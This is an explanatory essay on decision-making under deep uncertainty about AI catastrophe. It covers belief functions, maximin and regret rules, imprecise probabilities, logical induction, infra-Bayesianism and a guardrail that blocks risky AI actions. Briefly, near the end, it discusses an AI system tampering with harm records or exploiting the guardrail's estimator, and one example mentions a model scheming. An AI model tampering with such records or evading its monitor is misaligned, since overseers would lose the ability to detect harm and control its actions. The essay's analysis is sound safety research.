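The computer scientist Judea Pearl interprets Belief as the probability that the available evidence is enough to prove a claim. This can be much lower than the probability that the claim is true. He accepts that people sometimes want to know the chance of proof. For example, a construction manager may ask how likely it is that shortages will force a design change. But an engineer repairing a circuit needs to know how likely a part is to be faulty, whether or not anyone could prove it.

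In Pearl's best example, Mary has made either a ham sandwich or a turkey one. Peter tosses a fair coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50% whichever filling Mary used. But his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that Peter guessed correctly unless the filling is known. His Belief rises to 50% if he learns that the filling is ham, and also if he learns that it is turkey. Someone who acted on Belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, though the answer couldn't affect the chance of winning.

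Dempster's rule can also make ignorance disappear when nobody has learned the missing information. For example, a court will find one of three prisoners guilty, and each is equally likely. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first prisoner is guilty could now be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the jailer's habits. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility. This is a serious fault because Lohn recommends the method for making ignorance explicit.

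Pearl adds that belief functions handle conditional claims badly. Suppose one rule supports a conclusion with certainty 0.9 if some condition holds, and another supports it with certainty 0.7 if the condition doesn't hold. The conclusion should get at least 0.7 either way. But the usual way of encoding such rules can prove the conclusion only by using both, so it multiplies their certainties and gives 0.63. Arguments about AI risk contain many conditional claims, such as claims about what would happen with or without a pause.

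Lohn quotes Pearl's praise of belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence of his abstract, Pearl objects that the available methods for combining evidence can't use this richness and that simpler methods based on likelihoods rival them. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer calls Pearl's review of the problems thorough but continues to defend the theory.

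### Two more questions for an expert

Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that different rules for combining evidence give different answers, and accepts that some of the answers are paradoxical. For example, suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a bug caused a model's misbehaviour and 1% sure that the model was scheming, while another is 99% sure that a hacker caused it and 1% sure of scheming. Each has ruled out the other's favourite explanation, so combining their views with Dempster's rule makes scheming certain. Bayes' rule would do the same if the likelihoods were zero, so investigators should avoid ruling out explanations completely.

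Lohn also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are no easier to elicit than probabilities, since both are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". They could be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. Lohn wants a better way to think and talk about the risk. He doesn't rest his case on accuracy, and there are no past AI catastrophes to measure it against.

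For that purpose, his practical recommendation is much better than the arithmetic. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would expose what Karnofsky calls a modesty probability, because an expert who gave one would have to admit to having little evidence for either outcome. This would work even if experts answered in words and nobody combined the answers using Dempster's rule.

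## Decision rules that do not need a single probability

A minister may ask experts how strong the evidence for and against an AI catastrophe is, get honest answers, and still have only a range such as 1% to 40% to work with. The minister has to decide anyway. Suppose the government can let companies proceed with a more powerful kind of AI or restrict it, with these payoffs in arbitrary units:

| | AI is safe | AI is not safe |
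|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +10 | −100 |
| Restrict | +2 | −5 |

Restricting AI gives up most of the benefit if AI is safe and still leaves a small loss if it isn't, perhaps because not every developer obeys.

### Which side of 7.8%

If p is the probability that AI isn't safe, the expected value of proceeding is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. The expected value of restricting is 2(1 − p) − 5p, or 2 − 7p. The two are equal when p is 8/103, or about 7.8%. Restricting has the higher expected value if p is above that figure, and proceeding does if p is below it.

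The minister therefore only needs an expert to say whether the risk is above or below 7.8%. If −100 stands for extinction, Hubinger's "more than 10%" is precise enough, and so is a range from 10% to 60%. Two experts at 15% and 80% would support the same decision despite their large disagreement about the risk. The concerned and sceptical forecasters, who began at 25% and 0.1%, would disagree about what to do.

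The threshold depends on the payoffs, which are also judgements. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might replace −100 with −10,000. The threshold would then be 0.08%, and restricting would be the better choice even at the sceptics' 0.1%. AI experts have no special authority on how bad extinction would be compared with losing the benefits of AI, so agreement about probabilities wouldn't end the argument.

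Thresholds also work best for yes-or-no choices. A minister deciding how much to spend on safety research faces a separate threshold for each extra million pounds, and a wide range of probabilities will usually include many of them.

### Worst cases and regrets

Some rules don't use probabilities at all. One is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of proceeding is −100 and the worst result of restricting is −5, so a minister who follows maximin restricts.

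Minimax regret compares each option with the one that would have been best. Restricting earns 8 less than proceeding if AI is safe, and proceeding earns 95 less than restricting if it isn't. These shortfalls are called regrets, and the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again restricting.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose that unsafe AI would cause an expensive accident rather than a catastrophe, so that −12 replaces −100:

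| | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −12 | 7 |
| Restrict | −5 | 8 |

With these payoffs, a minister who follows maximin still restricts, but one who follows minimax regret now proceeds. A minister who maximises expected value restricts only if the probability of harm is above 53%.

Neither rule requires a probability, but in this table each picks the same option as a particular probability would. Unsafe AI is the worse outcome for both options, so maximin gives the same answer as being certain that AI isn't safe. Minimax regret gives the same answer as a credence of 50%, because when both outcomes are equally likely, the option with the smaller regret has the higher expected value. A minister who uses minimax regret to avoid the principle of indifference would therefore make the choice that principle recommends. Minimax regret always matches a 50% credence when there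 are two options and two outcomes, but not in general.

### Rules for a range of credences

Plain maximin ignores the minister's range of 1% to 40%. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes a version that uses it, called Γ-maximin, which picks the option whose lowest expected value within the range is highest. With the original payoffs, the lowest expected values are −34 for proceeding and −0.8 for restricting, both at 40%, so the minister restricts. If the range were 1% to 5%, the lowest values would be 4.5 and 1.65, and the minister would proceed. With no information about the probabilities, the rule becomes plain maximin.

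Maximality is more permissive, rejecting an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every credence in the set. At 1%, proceeding has an expected value 7.0 higher than restricting, but at 40%, restricting has the higher value by 33.2, so the minister may do either. If the whole range lies on one side of 7.8%, maximality gives the same answer as the threshold. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively credits maximality to the economist Amartya Sen. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that both rules reduce to maximising expected value when the set contains only one probability.

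As in DiGiovanni's example of the extra signatures, a small change in benefit needn't determine which option to choose. If the benefit of proceeding with safe AI rose from 10 to 11, the minister could still choose either option. Critics call this paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) answers that one reason to use sets of probabilities is to represent options that nobody can compare. This defends maximality well as a description of someone's beliefs, but it doesn't help the minister much. If the government can't decide, companies will proceed, so a rule that permits both options favours whatever happens by default.

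Elga raised the related objection that someone with a range of probabilities may refuse two bets that together guarantee a profit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a rule for imprecise probabilities that forbids refusing both, and Elga accepted this in an erratum. But that rule has counterintuitive results in other decisions.

A simple example from Troffaes shows how these rules differ. A coin has a probability of heads somewhere between 28% and 70%. One available bet pays 2.35 however the coin lands. Three others pay 4 on heads only, 4 on tails only, and 3 on heads or 2 on tails. Whatever the probability of heads, at least one of those three has an expected value of 2.4 or more. Γ-maximin nevertheless chooses the fixed 2.35, and maximality permits it, because no single rival is better across the whole range. E-admissibility, a stricter rule,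 permits only options that are best under at least one credence in the set, so it rules out the fixed 2.35.

Nobody who knew the coin's probability of heads would take the fixed payment, but the person choosing doesn't know it and so can't tell which of the other bets is better. Someone who cares a lot about the worst case may reasonably accept a small guaranteed sacrifice.

### What goes in the table

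Maximin gives the same answer however unlikely the worst case is. If the probability that AI isn't safe were one in a trillion, a minister who followed maximin would still restrict, because −100 is in the table. The minister would give up a nearly certain gain of 8 to avoid a risk smaller than many that governments routinely accept.

A remote possibility can also reverse the choice under maximin. Suppose there is a third outcome, in which a reckless country builds dangerous AI first if this one holds back. Proceeding is worth −100 in that case and restricting −120. Restricting now has the lower worst case, so under maximin the minister should proceed. Under minimax regret the minister should still restrict, because the largest regret is 20 from restricting and 95 from proceeding. A one-in-a-million chance of the new outcome would hardly change the expected value of either option.

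Unlike the principle of indifference, maximin and minimax regret give the same answers if someone divides "AI is not safe" into ten kinds of disaster with the same payoffs. But adding a disaster with a new payoff can change the answer, and that one disaster may determine the whole decision, while leaving it off the list treats it as impossible. Choosing what to list therefore settles much of what a prior would have settled, and people who disagree about priors will probably disagree about the list.

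Minimax regret also depends on which options are available. The rule favoured proceeding in the table with −12, but this changes if the minister can also choose a permanent ban worth −6 if AI is safe and 0 if it isn't. The ban's largest regret is 16, so the minister rejects it. But the ban is the best choice if AI isn't safe, so adding it raises the largest regret from proceeding from 7 to 12. The largest regret from restricting stays at 8, so the minister should now restrict. It is hard to see why a ban the minister rejects should change the choice between the other two options.

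### The humble cosmologist

Averaging over wide uncertainty can also give remote possibilities a lot of influence. In a thought experiment called the humble cosmologist paradox, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that someone will shut down. The cosmologist says he doesn't know. Pressed for a number, he says the risk is between 10^(−100) and 1, and gives a 1% chance to each of the hundred powers of ten in between. The journalist averages these risks and prints that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown, although the cosmologist's median figure was 10^(−50).

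The average is about 0.43%, so the journalist's calculation is correct. Around 90% of that average comes from the 1% chance that the risk is between 10% and 100%. The cosmologist gave that range 1% only because he divided his uncertainty equally among a hundred ranges. If he had started at 10^(−1000) and spread his uncertainty in the same way, the average would have been ten times lower. He meant his answer to express complete ignorance, but the average depends on his arbitrary lower limit.

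Suppose a machine would remove the risk of shutdown but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. If the cosmologist uses his average, he should switch it on, which seems absurd for someone with no evidence that the simulators exist. Γ-maximin, a worst-case rule, makes the problem worse. Because his range goes up to 100%, it would recommend switching the machine on even if the chance of destroying everything were 50%. Maximality permits either choice.

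His best option is to reject the 1% chance he gave to the risk exceeding 10%, unless he believes it. If he does, the average is right, and he has a good reason to find out more before anyone switches on a machine. "There is a 1% chance that we are in serious danger" would also have been a better headline than "1 in 230", which sounds like a measurement, because it suggests that research is needed.

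The same thing can happen with AI. Imagine a forecaster who gives 5% to a theory on which AI almost certainly kills everyone, 70% to one on which the risk is 1%, and 25% to one on which it is one in a trillion. Her overall probability of disaster is 5.7%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the first theory. According to the original table, she should proceed, but if she gave the first theory 7.1% and reduced the others in proportion, she would cross the threshold and should restrict. It is reasonable for her decision to depend on the first theory's probability if she reached the 5% by studying the theory's arguments, but not if the 5% is a modesty probability.

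### What a limited reasoner can do

She would also find it hard to calculate her credences properly, because applying Bayes' rule exactly means working out how well every hypothesis predicts the evidence. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, gives the example of finding out which variables in a system cause which. There are 29,281 ways to connect five variables without loops, and about 4 × 10^18 ways to connect ten. No person or computer can go through every hypothesis about something as complicated as the future of AI.

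Approximation often helps, but Davis notes that for many common problems, no known efficient method gives even an approximate answer in every case. Non-Bayesian rules of thumb can sometimes do better with the same resources. A limited reasoner has an extra reason to use thresholds, because she can stop calculating once the answer is clearly above or below the threshold.

Philosophers disagree about whether such limits change what people ought to believe. If rationality requires perfect consistency, everyone is irrational. Lopez-Wild objects in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that this puts a careful planner in the same category as someone who relies on horoscopes. But if rationality depends on each person's abilities, there is no general standard. Lopez-Wild proposes an intermediate standard that requires only what some computer program could do with unlimited time and memory.

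Lopez-Wild's main result is a proof that, for a broad class of problems, any credences a program can compute must be countably additive. The probability that one of an infinite list of incompatible possibilities is true must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. A reasoner who considers infinitely many theories about AI therefore can't treat them all as equally likely, because if each had probability zero, the sum would be zero instead of 1. The reasoner must favour some theories from the start, but the result doesn't determine which ones. It also doesn't show what a minister could work out before a vote, because computability ignores limits on time and memory.

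Logical induction describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's credence is 50%, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only limited losses.

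This requirement is weaker than avoiding every Dutch book. A logical inductor may be only 80% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem for a while, as long as traders can't keep making money from mistakes of this kind. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that meets the requirement. It learns patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check each one. For a digit of pi too far along to calculate, it should eventually give about a 10% chance to each possible value, which is sensible for a limited reasoner even though the digit is already fixed.

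Logical induction also gives prices to statements that nobody can prove or disprove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid only when someone found a proof would price the chance of a proof rather than the chance of truth. Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares across every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what has been proved so far. A claim and its opposite then get prices that add up to 1, even if nobody ever settles them.

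Logical induction is an attractive model for hard-to-test claims, but its guarantee concerns the long run. The reasoner can make large mistakes early on, as long as traders can't exploit them forever. This is acceptable for a mathematician who can correct a mistake later, but a government that wrongly decided AI was safe might not be able to correct its mistake.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

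The true hypothesis may also not be among those a reasoner considers, which breaks the realizability assumption behind many Bayesian guarantees. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a coin that lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. A Bayesian who assumes independent tosses with a fixed but unknown chance of heads never learns this pattern. At the end of each long run, the Bayesian gives a probability of about two-thirds to whichever side is about to stop appearing.

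Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. It combines imprecise probabilities with a worst-case rule. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, a hypothesis can describe only part of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0". Formally, a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the description. The agent judges each plan by its lowest expected value across the set, as if an opponent called Murphy chose the distribution.

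Gelb shows how this can prevent losses. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. Omega chooses one to ask. A player who bets on the answer wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance and expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega knows how Bob would answer and asks a question he will get wrong if either qualifies. Bob wins only when he would get both right, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average.

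Ingrid, who uses infra-Bayesianism, allows for every way Omega might choose the question. In the worst case, any answer loses money on average, so she refuses to bet. Bob could also avoid losing money by adopting a crude hypothesis that he wins only a quarter of these bets, without modelling Omega in detail. Gelb replies that Bob would then need an odd theory of cause and effect, in which his own answer influences the truth. The example shows that Bob needs a better hypothesis, but he could get one without using a set of distributions.

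Updating is harder for an infra-Bayesian agent than for an ordinary Bayesian one, because the worst case depends on the agent's whole plan. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". It plans to say "tails" after tails. If it also says "tails" after heads, it expects 0.5 in the first world and 0.75 in the second. If it says "heads" after heads, it expects 1 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. Saying "tails" after heads is therefore better in the worst case, with an expected 0.5 rather than 0.25.

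Once the coin has landed heads, both answers look equally good, since each has a payoff of 1 in one world and 0 in the other. An agent that considered only the remaining payoffs might abandon its best plan. Appel and Kosoy's updating rule prevents this by having the agent keep a record of the payoff it would have received in each world if the coin had landed tails.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove that such agents can learn. The agent's hypotheses don't need to include the true model of the world, only a true constraint on how the world behaves. They measure the agent's shortfall from the best payoff the constraint guarantees. In the two kinds of problem they work out in detail, the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing 100 times as many rounds increases it about tenfold. They don't provide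 a computationally efficient algorithm, and the result assumes the agent can keep playing after mistakes.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent. In one experiment, it repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which gave a reward more often than the other. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the more frequently rewarding lever sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with one. The table gives results for the agents that always chose the lever they currently rated highest. Regret is the total expected shortfall from the best policy for an agent that knew which world it was in.

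| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 99% prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 1% prior | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a 1% prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. Whether the protection is worth the extra regret depends on how likely risky worlds are, which is the probability the agent was supposed to do without. The experiment also favored the agent, because its designers had included the trap among the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't protect an agent from a danger that all its hypotheses rule out.

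### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and others describe a rule that uses credences but doesn't average them. A guardrail checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm might be above a limit. They first imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally supported by the evidence, and one of whom is right. The majority may be wrong about an action, but if even the most worried member puts the probability of harm below the limit, the true probability must be below it too.

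Real theories aren't equally well supported, and almost any action is dangerous according to some far-fetched theory. The guardrail therefore ignores theories that have become too implausible. It ranks them by credence and keeps each one whose credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of that theory and all those above it. The highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is the bound. Suppose there are three theories about an action:

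| Theory | Credence after the evidence | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.1% |
| Second | 29.9% | 2% |
| Third | 0.1% | 60% |

The average probability of harm is 0.7%. If α is 5%, the guardrail drops the third theory and the bound is 2%. If α is 0.04%, it keeps all three and the bound is 60%. With the minister's 7.8% as the limit, the guardrail allows the action when α is 5% and blocks it when α is 0.04%.

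The proof uses the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against a true theory. The chance that a true theory's credence will ever fall below a twentieth of its prior is at most 5%. To be 95% sure that the true theory always stays on the list, a designer must therefore choose an α smaller than 5% of that theory's prior. If the prior is 1%, α must be below 0.05%, which in this example keeps the third theory on the list and blocks the action.

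The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so doesn't know its prior either. If the prior is as tiny as Christiano feared in his exchange with Cohen, α must be tiny too, and the guardrail may block almost everything. The bound also requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, and the guardrail to use the exact credences. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version that doesn't need α but requires independent observations drawn in the same way each time. This version guarantees safety only after enough data, and it doesn't specify how much.

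Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that chose among ten options up to 25 times. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to averaging when the list of theories is complete and the prior is reasonable, as they were here.

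The bound applies to one action at a time. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one. The bound also does not limit how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks.

Someone also has to supply data about harm, and an AI system might tamper with the records. Before any tampering occurs, the theory that predicts harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration, so the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the true theory. A practical guardrail would have to estimate all these probabilities with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop the agent from learning to exploit the network's mistakes.
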